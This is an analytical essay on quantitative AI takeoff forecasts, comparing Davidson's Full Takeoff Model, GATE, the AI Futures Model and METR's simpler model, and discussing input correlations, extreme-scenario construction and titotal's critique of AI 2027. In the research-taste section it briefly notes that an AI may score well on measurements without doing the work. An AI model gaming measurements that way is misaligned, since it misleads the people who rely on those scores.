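The spread of takeoff lengths is almost symmetrical in proportional terms, so in years it extends further above the median than below it. This raises the mean to 5.1 years, compared with a median of 2.9.

According to Open Philanthropy's summary, takeoffs of less than a year come mostly from two situations. In one, the gap is small and developers can still devote a much larger share of the world's chips to a single training run. In the other, AI has already automated a significant part of AI research by the time it can do 20% of the economy's tasks. Neither situation requires every input to be extreme.

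Percentiles of different quantities do not together describe a single scenario. The median date for full automation, early 2043, is five years after the median date for 20% automation, early 2038, yet the median takeoff lasts less than three years. This is because the run with the median value for one quantity seldom has the median value for another. Combining the 10th percentile for the date of AGI with the 10th percentile for takeoff length may likewise describe a future that hardly any run produced. A plot in Coefficient Giving's edition of Davidson's summary avoids this problem by showing the runs' takeoff lengths against their dates of full automation.

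### Why the median gap fell from 4 to 3.3 OOMs

Some draws imply that AI in 2022 could readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research, which contradicts what people already knew at the time. When the program finds such a draw, it keeps the training requirement and redraws all the other inputs until the contradiction disappears. This lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

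The FTM's rule for partial automation explains the fall. Under this rule, AI can do 1% of tasks when effective compute is still below the AGI training requirement by about 1.47 times the gap, measured in OOMs. With a requirement of 10³⁰, the largest training run by 2022 (3 × 10²⁴ operations) was 5.5 OOMs short of AGI, so the gap can be at most about 3.8 OOMs (5.5 ÷ 1.47).

The table shows the same calculation for other requirements, assuming that the gap ranges from 1 to 8 OOMs. It does not include the correlations or the separate check on AI research.

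| Training requirement | Widest gap that passes (OOMs) | Chance that the first draw passes | Median gap among draws that pass (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 2.4 | 23% | 1.7 |
| 10³⁰ | 3.8 | 46% | 2.4 |
| 10³³ | 5.8 | 72% | 3.2 |
| 10³⁶ | 7.8 | 98% | 3.9 |
| 10³⁸ | 8 (the whole range) | 100% | 4.0 |

The gap's median stays at 4 OOMs when requirements are high but falls when they are low, so the median over all runs is below 4.

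Davidson kept the training requirements fixed when redrawing other inputs because Cotra had already adjusted their distribution to reflect that nobody seemed close to training transformative AI. Redrawing them too would count the same evidence twice. If the program discarded the whole set of inputs after each failure, a requirement of 10²⁸ would keep less than a quarter of its intended weight relative to 10³⁶ (third column of the table), and the runs would shift towards harder AGI and slower takeoff.

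### How rare a combination of seven extremes is

Setting every input to its aggressive value and running the model once is a much quicker way to get a fast scenario. The result is hard to interpret because its probability depends almost entirely on how the inputs are related.

Suppose each of the seven inputs in Davidson's ranking has a 10% chance of being at least as extreme as its aggressive value. The chance that all seven are that extreme is 1 in 10 million if the inputs are independent and 1 in 10 if they are perfectly correlated. For the cases in between, the table uses a *normal copula*, which draws correlated values from bell curves and then converts each to its input's distribution.

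The last two columns concern the length of takeoff and are based on three assumptions: each aggressive value halves that length, the effects multiply, and the logarithm of each input's effect follows a bell curve. Under these assumptions, setting all seven inputs to their aggressive values makes takeoff 2⁷, or 128, times as fast.

| Correlation between each pair | All seven inputs at least that extreme | Speed-up at which the fastest tenth of takeoffs begins | Chance of a speed-up of at least 128-fold |
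|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 million | 6-fold | 1 in 2,900 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 5,000 | 18-fold | 1 in 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 300 | 39-fold | 1 in 22 |
| 0.75 | 1 in 60 | 74-fold | 1 in 13 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 128-fold | 1 in 10 |

The third column comes from a short formula. Count each halving of takeoff as one step, so that seven aggressive values add up to seven steps. Independent inputs partly cancel, because some turn out slow while others turn out fast, and the spread of their sum grows only with the square root of their number. The fastest tenth therefore begins at √7, or 2.6 steps, and 2^2.6 is about 6. With a correlation of *c* between each pair, it begins at

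√(7 + 42*c*) steps

where 42 is the number of ordered pairs among seven inputs. At a correlation of 0.5 this is 5.3 steps, or a 39-fold speed-up.

A 6-fold speed-up shortens the median takeoff of three years to about six months, a 39-fold speed-up to four weeks, and a 128-fold speed-up to nine days. Treating the nine-day takeoff as the one-in-ten fast case means assuming that the seven inputs are perfectly correlated.

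The seven halvings have a larger combined effect than the FTM's results suggest, since the fastest tenth of those results begins at only 3.6 times the median speed. But the effect of correlation on the answer doesn't depend on how large the halvings' effect is. Even a weak correlation of 0.25 makes the combination of seven extremes about 2,000 times as likely as it would be with no correlation.

The second and fourth columns measure different things, and forecasters mostly need the fourth. Takeoff can be 128 times as fast without all seven inputs reaching their aggressive values, because a few very extreme inputs can make up for the rest. If the inputs are independent, takeoff that fast is thousands of times as likely as all seven doing so.

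*GATE* describes an online version of the model in which users can load ready-made bundles that set parameters to their 5th or 95th percentile values. A bundle of 95th-percentile inputs does not give a 95th-percentile outcome, though the two are easy to confuse. With seven independent inputs of equal strength, only about one random draw in 150,000 would give a more extreme result than the bundle. Such bundles are useful for finding out what the model can produce, but not how likely those results are.

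### Combinations that cannot happen

Mixing aggressive and conservative values can produce contradictions. A low training requirement and a wide gap might be defensible separately, but together they imply that AI could do far more work in 2022 than it could.

Some combinations of inputs at the slow end are also impossible. *GATE* cites work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that the time needed to move data between chips severely limits training beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ physical operations. Suppose AGI requires 10³⁸ operations with 2020 algorithms and software improves only a thousandfold. Training it would then take 10³⁵ physical operations, at least 10,000 times the top of that range. Developers would have to find better algorithms or a different way to train, or AGI would not arrive. A model that multiplies computation and software efficiency into one number leaves out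 this limit and treats the training run as an expensive one that the world will eventually afford.

Low requirements can also work against other aggressive values. Davidson warns in Open Philanthropy's summary that below about 10²⁸ operations, there may be too few copies of AGI to speed up research much. A value that is aggressive in its effect on the gap or the share of chips would then be conservative in its effect on the amount of AI labour.

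### Where extreme inputs take a model outside its working range

GATE searches for the investment plan that makes people best off over time, and this search can fail. Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that such failures make predictions unreliable in certain parameter ranges. It advises users who get an unintuitive result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes substantially.

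This check takes little effort, but it can't establish whether a result is correct. A large jump is a reason to examine the run in detail, but a real threshold can also make results change quickly, as they do when returns to software research are close to 1. A stable result may still be wrong if the search fails in the same way at neighbouring settings.

GATE also excludes some fast scenarios by design. It assumes that general technological progress continues at a fixed pace however capable AI becomes. *GATE* gives computational difficulty as one reason. If AI could speed up all technology, growth would become infinite at a finite date under many settings, and the model cannot easily find the best plan when future consumption has no limit. In a review of the model, Greenblatt objected that GATE's assumptions about research and chip manufacturing effectively ignore superhuman performance.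 If that is right, GATE's fastest settings do not give an upper limit on the speed of takeoff.

Thresholds cause a further problem for the seven-input example, which assumes that each input has the same proportional effect whatever the others are. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a more recent model that covers the path to superintelligence, shows why this assumption can fail. In most of its fast takeoffs, each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last. In the fastest takeoffs, better *research taste* (skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments) can produce this acceleration alone, if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

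If the inputs together cross the model's threshold, takeoff can last months. If they don't, progress may stall until developers get more computing power. With one forecaster's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that going from full automation of coding to superintelligence takes less than a year, a 17% chance that it takes one to three years, and a 57% chance that it takes longer or never happens. In such a model, moving one input towards its aggressive value may have little effect until the others have brought the model close to the threshold, and a large effect after that.

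### The error of treating linked inputs as independent

Long lists of conditions create the opposite danger. An analyst who multiplies seven probabilities of 10% as if they were independent will dismiss the combination as a one-in-10-million event when the true chance could be one in 300.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a common form of this mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. For example, the statistician Nate Silver forecast Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination by dividing the path to it into six stages. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. On Silver's reasoning, the chance of passing the last two should have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that the market price corresponds to something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates, followed by a 90% chance of getting through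 the convention.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main criticism, that each probability must be conditional on the earlier stages having happened. Someone who imagines Trump winning months of primaries must also consider what they would have learned about Trump and the voters by then. Multiplying is correct if the probabilities are conditional, but people tend to use the probabilities they would have given at the start.

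The seven inputs work in the same way. Each has a 10% chance of being extreme if nothing is known about the others. With a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 32% if one other input is extreme, and to about 75% if all six others are, because whatever made those six extreme has probably affected the seventh too.

Multiplying probabilities as if inputs were independent also makes the result depend on how many inputs the modeller uses. If the FTM split each of the seven inputs in two, the calculated chance that all were extreme would drop from one in 10 million to one in 100 trillion, although nothing about AI would have changed. The FTM limits this problem by setting correlations between groups of inputs. According to Epoch AI's instructions, users can adjust these correlations in a spreadsheet.

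Combining conditions can also mislead when not all of them are necessary. A fast takeoff can come from a narrow gap, high returns to software research, or early automation of AI research, and any one of these reduces the need for the others. The chance that all three hold is much lower than the chance of a fast takeoff.

### How strong the FTM's correlations should be

Davidson says in a footnote to the summary from Open Philanthropy that the correlations in the Monte Carlo analysis are probably too strong, which makes the extremes too extreme. He adds that the hard limits on each input's range have the opposite effect.

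In the seven-input example, the two errors can almost cancel. If the true correlation is 0.25 and the inputs have no hard limits, the fastest tenth of takeoffs begins at an 18-fold speed-up. Now suppose a modeller sets the correlation at 0.5 and, as in the FTM, treats the aggressive and conservative values as hard limits with log-uniform draws between them. The fastest tenth then begins at a 17-fold speed-up.

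The errors from the FTM's two simplifications do not cancel further out in the tails. With hard limits, a speed-up of more than 128-fold is impossible, while in the version without limits it happens about once in 60 draws. The FTM's 10th and 90th percentiles may therefore be reasonable even if both simplifications are wrong, but its 1st and 99th percentiles deserve less trust. The number of runs adds little to this uncertainty, since the fastest 1% still contains about 90 runs. The uncertainty comes mainly from possible errors in Davidson's ranges and correlations, which more runs would not reveal.

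Researchers can't estimate most of these correlations from historical data. They can count how often fast growth in chip spending has accompanied fast growth in research staff, but the training requirement for AGI has a single true value that nobody has observed. Its correlation with the gap describes how a forecaster who learned one would revise their estimate of the other, so the best support for that correlation is an argument about causes.

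### Inputs that belong together

When the FTM appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested changing three of its inputs together. He lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations, narrowed the gap from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, and raised returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5. He left everything else at Davidson's best guess. With these settings, AI can do 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway growth begins in mid-2028.

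Kokotajlo narrowed the gap because he had lowered the requirement, reasoning that if AGI is easier to train, the gap is probably smaller too. The FTM's rule supports this. A requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ is 5 OOMs above the largest training run by 2022. If only the requirement changed and the gap stayed at 4 OOMs, AI could already have done nearly 9% of cognitive tasks in 2022, more than enough to trigger the wake-up in investment. With a gap of 2 OOMs, it could have done none, which fits Davidson's estimate of less than 1%.

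A gap of 2 OOMs looks aggressive compared with the best guess of 4, and only a sixth of the FTM's initial draws are that narrow. But Kokotajlo's requirement limits the gap to at most 3.4 OOMs, and the median of the remaining draws is 2.2, so a gap of 2 is close to the middle. Only the requirement is extreme, and multiplying its probability by one in six would count the same judgement twice.

The higher returns to software research have a separate justification. Kokotajlo favoured 2.5 in any scenario because it fits the measured pace of algorithmic progress better than Davidson's cautious figure. Someone could therefore accept the low training requirement and still reject the higher returns. The three settings amount to two separate judgements, one about how hard AGI is to train and one about returns to software research.

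The case for a slow takeoff can also start from a single cause. In the strongest version Davidson could construct, training on short tasks produces AI worth trillions of dollars, but full automation needs training on long tasks, which takes more than 100,000 times as much effective compute. The need for long-task training would make both the requirement high and the gap wide. Davidson adds that in this case the gap should set a minimum for the requirement, instead of the requirement setting a maximum for the gap. By the FTM's rule, a gap of 7 OOMs implies a requirement of at least 6 × 10³⁴ operations.

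Davidson's slow case also includes slow growth in investment, which fits less well. AI worth trillions of dollars would give companies a strong reason to invest more, and Davidson argues elsewhere in the summary that it would lead to very large increases in investment. A forecaster who keeps slow investment in the scenario needs a reason for it, such as a shortage of chip factories or a belief among investors that AI won't be able to do the remaining tasks.

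### Building a defensible extreme scenario

The following procedure produces a fast or slow scenario with a probability that its author can defend.

1. **Choose the outcome and its probability first.** An example is a takeoff so short that only one in ten would be shorter. This prevents the author from choosing extreme inputs and guessing afterwards how likely the result is.

2. **Name a cause.** It might be that AI cannot take over part of a job until it can do nearly all of it, or that full automation needs feedback from months-long tasks. Change the inputs that this cause affects, and leave the rest at their best guesses.

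3. **Set linked inputs one after another.** Once the training requirement is fixed, choose the gap from the values that remain plausible given that requirement. Then choose the growth of investment given both.

4. **Keep each change moderate if many inputs move.** With seven equally strong and independent inputs, a one-in-ten fast case needs each of them only at the point that 31% of its draws exceed in the aggressive direction. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 17%. Values at the 10% point are right only if the inputs move in perfect step.

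5. **Check the scenario against known facts and limits.** Work out how many tasks AI could do today under these inputs, how many physical operations the largest training run would need, and whether takeoff would be shorter than the time it takes to train a model. The nine-day takeoff in the seven-input example fails the last of these unless AI can improve without a new training run.

6. **Nudge the inputs.** If a change of a few per cent transforms the result, find out whether the model has crossed a real threshold or its calculation has failed.

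7. **Find the scenario's place among the Monte Carlo runs.** Count how many runs have a takeoff at least as extreme, and look at the inputs of those closest to it. If they get there with quite different inputs, the scenario shows only one route to that outcome and may not be the most likely one.

8. **Repeat the count with other correlations and wider ranges.** Halve the correlations, then double them where possible. Treat the ends of each range as 5th and 95th percentiles, as Epoch AI's instructions do, instead of as hard limits. If the scenario's probability moves between 2% and 15%, report that range.

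## Testing whether the answer depends on the equations

A Monte Carlo analysis can produce only outcomes that its model's equations allow. In the FTM, AI takes over tasks gradually as effective compute rises. The narrowest gap in its runs is 1 OOM, so none of the 10,000 runs includes a single discovery that takes AI from 20% of tasks to all of them. A user could imitate such a jump by setting the gap near zero. But the FTM has no input for training data, so no setting can make progress stall for lack of data, and adding runs or widening ranges would not help. Modellers call doubt about a model's form *structural uncertainty*. Testing for it requires changing the equations and checking whether the answer changes.

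### Davidson's corrections from outside the model

Davidson handles structural uncertainty by adjusting the FTM's results by hand. In Open Philanthropy's summary, he adds about 10 percentage points to the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year. This allows for *discontinuities*, meaning jumps in capability much larger than the effort behind them would suggest. Otherwise, he lengthens takeoff by 30% to account for frictions.

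The two corrections nearly cancel at the median but not for the fastest takeoffs. About 15% of the FTM's runs have a takeoff of less than a year. Stretching every run by 30% lowers that share to just under 10%, and then adding 10 percentage points raises it to almost 20%. About half of Davidson's probability for a takeoff this fast therefore comes from a judgement made independently of the simulation.

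Davidson also considered a one-dimensional model, which gives AI a single level of ability instead of a share of tasks. It yields a takeoff of between half a year and 2 years, a range that excludes the FTM's median. Dividing the size of the gap by the speed of crossing it gives a similar answer if the gap is only 1 to 2 OOMs, as comparisons between human brains suggest. At 1.3 OOMs a year, crossing it takes 0.8 to 1.5 years. A single scale poorly describes AI that is far better than people at some tasks and useless at others, which is a good reason to prefer the FTM. Still, switching between the two models changes the answer about as much as varying the FTM's most influential input.

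### How the AI Futures Model works

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The model covers research inside one leading AI company instead of the whole economy. Its takeoff starts when AI can do all of the company's coding and ends at superintelligence, so it begins at roughly the point where the FTM's takeoff is already well advanced.

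| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace the company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Has the research taste of the best human researcher and makes all human researchers unnecessary |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work |
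| Superintelligence | Exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The last two milestones concern general ability, which the model infers from research ability by a conversion that its developers call very rough.

The model uses *time horizons* to estimate when coding will be automated. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, publishes the best-known series of time horizons. The model extends the trend in these measurements to the horizon an automated coder would need, then converts the result into effective compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, is unsure whether the required horizon is a month or a hundred years.

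Research then feeds back into software at each step of the simulation:

1. Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do, along an S-shaped curve.
2. Human and AI coding labour combine in a CES function with ρ at −2, a tighter bottleneck than Davidson's −0.5. A parallelisation penalty then reduces the total to its square root, so four times the labour counts as twice as much.
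3. Coding labour combines with the compute available for experiments. Here ρ is about −0.15, so the two inputs are slight complements. The result is the number of experiments that the company can get through.
4. That number is multiplied by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, to give research effort.
5. Research effort raises software efficiency, by less each time as ideas get harder to find. Better software and more chips raise effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

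In the equations, faster coding helps only until a shortage of chips limits experiments, whereas better taste multiplies the value of every experiment and has no such ceiling in the human range. The parallelisation penalty also doesn't apply to taste.

The model measures taste in standard deviations (SD) among human researchers. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 SD above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, so each SD multiplies the value by about 1.5. The model extends this rule to AI that is better than any person. If the best human researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, a superintelligent AI researcher is more than 9 SD above the median and gets about 50 times as much value from each experiment. A survey of 12 people gave some support for the rule within the human range. Beyond that range, the rule is an assumption about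 the model's form, which can't be tested by changing the numbers in the model.

### When taste alone can drive an acceleration

Suppose that AI does all the research, with the company's chips and coding labour fixed. Let *S* be software efficiency, β the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and *m* the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Then

growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^(*m* − β)

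If *m* is greater than β, each improvement in software makes the next one come sooner, which the developers call a *taste-only singularity*. Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/*m* − 1) times as long as the last. This is the formula for Davidson's software loop, with *m*/β in place of *r*. The two models therefore have a threshold of the same form, but AI adds more researchers in Davidson's model and better researchers in this one.

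With median inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, which corresponds to a ratio *m*/β of about 0.8. Taste alone then cannot sustain an acceleration, but the company can still reach superintelligence through growth in computing power. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In 17%, they speed up at least as much as in the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last and the equivalent ratio was about 2.

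### Which inputs matter in the newer model

The time from automated coder to superintelligence is most sensitive to how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Setting any one of several other inputs to the slow end of its range can also make takeoff last more than six and a half years. The table lists the influential inputs beside their nearest counterparts in Davidson's ranking.

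| Full Takeoff Model | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|
| Training requirements | Inputs to the time-horizon trend, which mainly affect when takeoff starts |
| Effective FLOP gap | How quickly taste improves, and how far AI must surpass the best researcher to reach TED-AI |
| Parallelisation penalty | Included, but not among the most influential |
| Returns to software research | Growth of software efficiency in 2024 |
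| Relative ease of automating AI research | Research taste of the first automated coder |
| Bottleneck from unautomated tasks | Slowdown from having a tenth of the compute for experiments, and the speed of research with unlimited coding labour |
| Trading training for running time | No counterpart |
| No counterpart | How much better the best human researchers' taste is than the median |

The rankings cover different stretches of AI progress, so they can differ without contradicting each other. The gap ranks high in both. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, Schneider-Joseph called it the most important estimated input to the FTM. The rate at which taste improves plays much the same role in the newer model, because both determine how much more effective compute it takes to get from one level of ability to the next.

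Training requirements look less important in the newer model, but they work in a similar way. In one experiment, making each doubling of the time horizon harder to achieve delayed the automated coder to January 2040 and gave a takeoff of four years and two months. Slowing the current trend instead, so that the automated coder arrived in December 2039, gave a takeoff of the same length. Both changes lengthen takeoff mainly by delaying its start, because the model assumes that computing power grows more slowly in later decades. A high requirement also lengthens takeoff in the FTM, because developers have less room to scale up by the time it starts. This result is more credible than either ranking alone because two sets of equations lead to it, though both depend on computing power growing more slowly in future.

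Compute for experiments matters more in the newer model. The 90% range for research speed with unlimited coding labour runs from twice to about 200 times the normal speed, so this input is influential partly because its value is so uncertain. The FTM also includes a limit from physical compute, but that limit is not among Davidson's top seven inputs.

### What the developers change by hand

With inputs from Eli Lifland, another of the developers, the median simulation takes about five years to go from automated coder to superintelligence. After considering what the model leaves out, Lifland himself gives a median estimate of about two years, and Kokotajlo's is one and a half.

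| | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Chance that takeoff lasts less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance that takeoff lasts less than three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland's corrections move his forecast of the automated coder later and make his forecast of takeoff shorter. The coder comes later mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data, since the model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with algorithms. Takeoff is shorter because the model omits AI's contribution to chip design, chip production and the wider economy. A company with abundant AI labour might also turn to research that needs fewer experiments. These omissions matter most when software cannot accelerate on its own, which explains why the chance of a takeoff under three years rises so much more than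 the chance of one under a year.

Kokotajlo also questions the model's link between early automated coding and fast takeoff. The two tend to occur together in the model partly because its developers specified that when coding skill improves quickly, research taste tends to as well. Kokotajlo suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because the world would have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then. Widening the ranges of the existing inputs would not settle this dispute, because it is about the direction of an effect. Kokotajlo thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about particular inputs' values.

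### The same question with eight inputs

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests how much of the newer model's complexity affects its forecast. Thomas Kwa, who wrote it, replaced 33 inputs with 8. Software efficiency *S* follows

growth rate of *S* = (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ ÷ *S*^β

where *L* is human labour, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so at 99% automation each of those tasks gets 100 times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ (zeta) state how much extra labour and compute help.

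Kwa assumed, in ways that slow progress, that AI never automates the last tasks, that abundant AI labour on some tasks cannot make up for a shortage on others, and that research taste has no separate effect. Kwa also assumed that labour and compute can substitute for each other somewhat more easily than in the AI Futures Model, which speeds progress. Kwa left out time horizons. In the AI Futures Model, the input that sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder could alone move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can define time horizons well enough to estimate that input.

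The median date for 99% automation of AI research is still 2032. The date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. The division between labour and compute matters little, because both grow quickly in the model.

The second of those inputs is the effective FLOP gap in another form. Kwa's range implies that going from automating 20% of AI research tasks to automating 99% takes between 3.9 and 10.9 OOMs of effective compute, with a midpoint of about 7.4. That midpoint is much larger than Davidson's best guess of 4 OOMs for the whole economy. Effective compute initially grows at about 1.1 OOMs a year in Kwa's model, close to the 1.3 in Davidson's slides. Dividing the gap by the growth rate gives between six and seven years for Kwa and about three for Davidson. The difference is mostly due to Kwa's wider gap.

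The formula also implies that automation speeds up research only a little when compute is the main constraint. For Kwa's range of α, roughly 0.1 to 0.35, automating 99% of tasks makes research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast as with no automation. METR still finds that research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035, mostly because of additional compute.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. The agreement between Kwa's simple model and the AI Futures Model is weaker support for this than it looks, because Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and kept its law for how ideas get harder to find. An error in that law would affect both models. The simple model is also of little use for studying takeoff after AI research is automated. It leaves out research taste and full automation,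 so its growth can keep accelerating only if its inputs do.

Older models give similar dates once their inputs are updated. The AI Futures Project reports that the FTM with updated inputs puts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while GATE's median inputs give 2034. The date of advanced AI therefore seems less sensitive to the choice of equations than the length of takeoff does.

### Why the forecast for coding moved later than *AI 2027*

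The model behind *AI 2027* forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI as productive as a company with 30 times its current number of programmers, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. It predicted January 2027, using median inputs and a time horizon that grows faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Model predicts December 2031. Its developers break down the roughly five-year difference as follows.

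| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for inputs, mainly those governing time horizons | 1 year |
| Smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments included as an input to software progress | 1 year |

About three of the five years come from changes to the equations, including a fix for a programming error. Better estimates of the old inputs would have accounted for only the other two.

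The treatment of diminishing returns is the clearest example. In the old model, if AI made research twice as productive, software efficiency grew twice as fast indefinitely. In the new one, it grows twice as fast at first, but further improvements get harder to find, and growth falls back towards its old rate. Suppose that software normally becomes five times as efficient each year and β is 0.5, a value within Kwa's range. A permanent doubling of research effort eventually makes software 2^(1/β), or four times, as efficient as it would otherwise have been. That is equal to about ten months of ordinary progress. In the old model, the same doubling would have put software five years ahead after five years.

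Changing the range for the size of AI's boost to research could not have corrected this, because the old equations made any boost last. A forecaster might have got the right date by entering an unrealistically small boost, but the model would then have been wrong about AI's current effect on research.

The forecasts have since moved earlier again. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project.

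### A curve that reached infinity from any starting point

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model. One objection concerned the curve used for 45% of its simulations, in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes *t* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take

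*t* + *td* + *td*² + … = *t* ÷ (1 − *d*)

With a first doubling of 4.5 months and *d* at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of ten working years, at 2,000 hours a year, excluding any speed-up from AI's help with research.

| Horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time | The same curve, shifted to fit the starting horizon |
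|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 seconds | 8.3 years | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years | 162 years |

In the third column, starting with an AI sixty billion times less capable on this measure delays the result by about eight months. The model's full distribution changed more, because the other simulations used different curves. When one reader tried a start of 15 nanoseconds, the median slipped to 2035 while the most likely date stayed in 2026. The original model also set *d* at 0.9 in every simulation that used the curve, so its Monte Carlo runs never varied the number that most affected when those simulations ended.

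The last column follows the developers' argument in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) that the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. With a start of 15 seconds, the first doubling would take 8.4 months instead of 4.5. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, which combines a very weak AI with a rate of progress that applies to a much stronger one, but it does not show that the curve has the right shape.

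The developers offer two arguments for the shape of the trend. The first is that AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such AI is possible with finite effective compute, the trend must eventually become faster than exponential. The second is that long tasks depend on a common set of skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can handle a one-year project needs to learn relatively little to handle a two-year one. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither determines when the acceleration starts or how sharp it is.

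Lifland's own estimates suggest that the curve is only approximate. He judged how hard it would be to extend the time horizon over different ranges, without checking what his answers implied for *d*. Comparing hours with weeks gave a *d* of 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave 0.7, so no single value matches both. He tried other functions, found none that was as simple and fitted better, and used a median of 0.92 for *d* in the new model.

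Past data do not show which equation is right either. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's measurements, and both fit about equally well. By 2030, one curve had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The developers agreed that many curves fit the data and that their original reasoning about the curve was underdeveloped, though they now think faster-than-exponential growth deserved more than 45% of the weight.

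Running the old model backwards was a more useful test. The backward run implied that AI had already made research much faster between 2022 and 2025, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates and led titotal to the programming error. Correcting that error delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections, prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, or found by the developers themselves, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. METR points out that backward runs are harder to use on models of automated research in general, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

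### Splitting research taste in two

A model can also go wrong by treating two different skills as one. Ron Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, divides research taste according to how easily developers can check it. The model, which Bodkin built with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, describes research as a chain of three steps:

1. Researchers run small experiments and pick the best result.
2. They apply it to a full-sized model. *Transfer* is the share of the gain that survives the increase in scale.
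3. People use the finished model for real work. *Validity* is how well the gain on the company's measurements carries over to what the company actually wanted, such as a more useful or more inventive system.

Developers can check transfer by running the larger experiment, so AI can practise predicting its results and learn from them. Validity is harder to learn because the outcome is difficult to measure, an AI may find ways to score well without doing the work, and some evidence appears only after people use the system.

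Bodkin started from a later version of the AI Futures Model, in which taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. He kept this rate for transfer and tried two rates for validity.

| Improvement in validity for each year of progress at the 2025 pace | Date of TED-AI |
|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | February 2029 |
| 3 SD | June 2027 |

With both skills improving at 3 SD, Bodkin's date is within a month of the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. His other changes, such as a more detailed account of how researchers spend their time, therefore seem to make little difference to the date, and the remaining 20 months come from the slower rate for validity. TED-AI arrives about seven months after the article's publication in November 2026 if both skills improve at 3 SD, and about 27 months after it if validity improves at the slower rate.

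The original model has only one rate for taste. Lowering it would also delay TED-AI, but would slow even the skills that AI can practise easily. A user who lowered that rate would get later dates without finding Bodkin's proposed reason for them, and would not know which measurement is relevant to it.

If each SD multiplies the value of AI's judgement by about 1.5, as in the December 2025 model, three years of progress at the 2025 pace multiply it by about 45 at the faster rate and 1.9 at the slower one. The slower rate is a sixth of the faster one, but it makes the wait only about four times as long, partly because transfer and the other parts of research keep improving in both cases.

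### What would decide between the two rates

Evidence that AI is currently worse at hard-to-check work would not show that it is improving more slowly at that work, a distinction Todd (2026) draws in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*. He finds rapid progress on nearly every kind of task, including philosophical argument, and estimates that AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. He thinks research taste is one of the few abilities that may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. His assessment makes Bodkin's lower rate look pessimistic, but it does not establish the higher one.

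How that lag changes would be more informative than its size. If validity improves as quickly as transfer, AI's judgement of what is valuable stays the same number of months behind its judgement of what will scale. If validity improves at a sixth of that rate, the lag grows by ten months for every year of progress at the 2025 pace.

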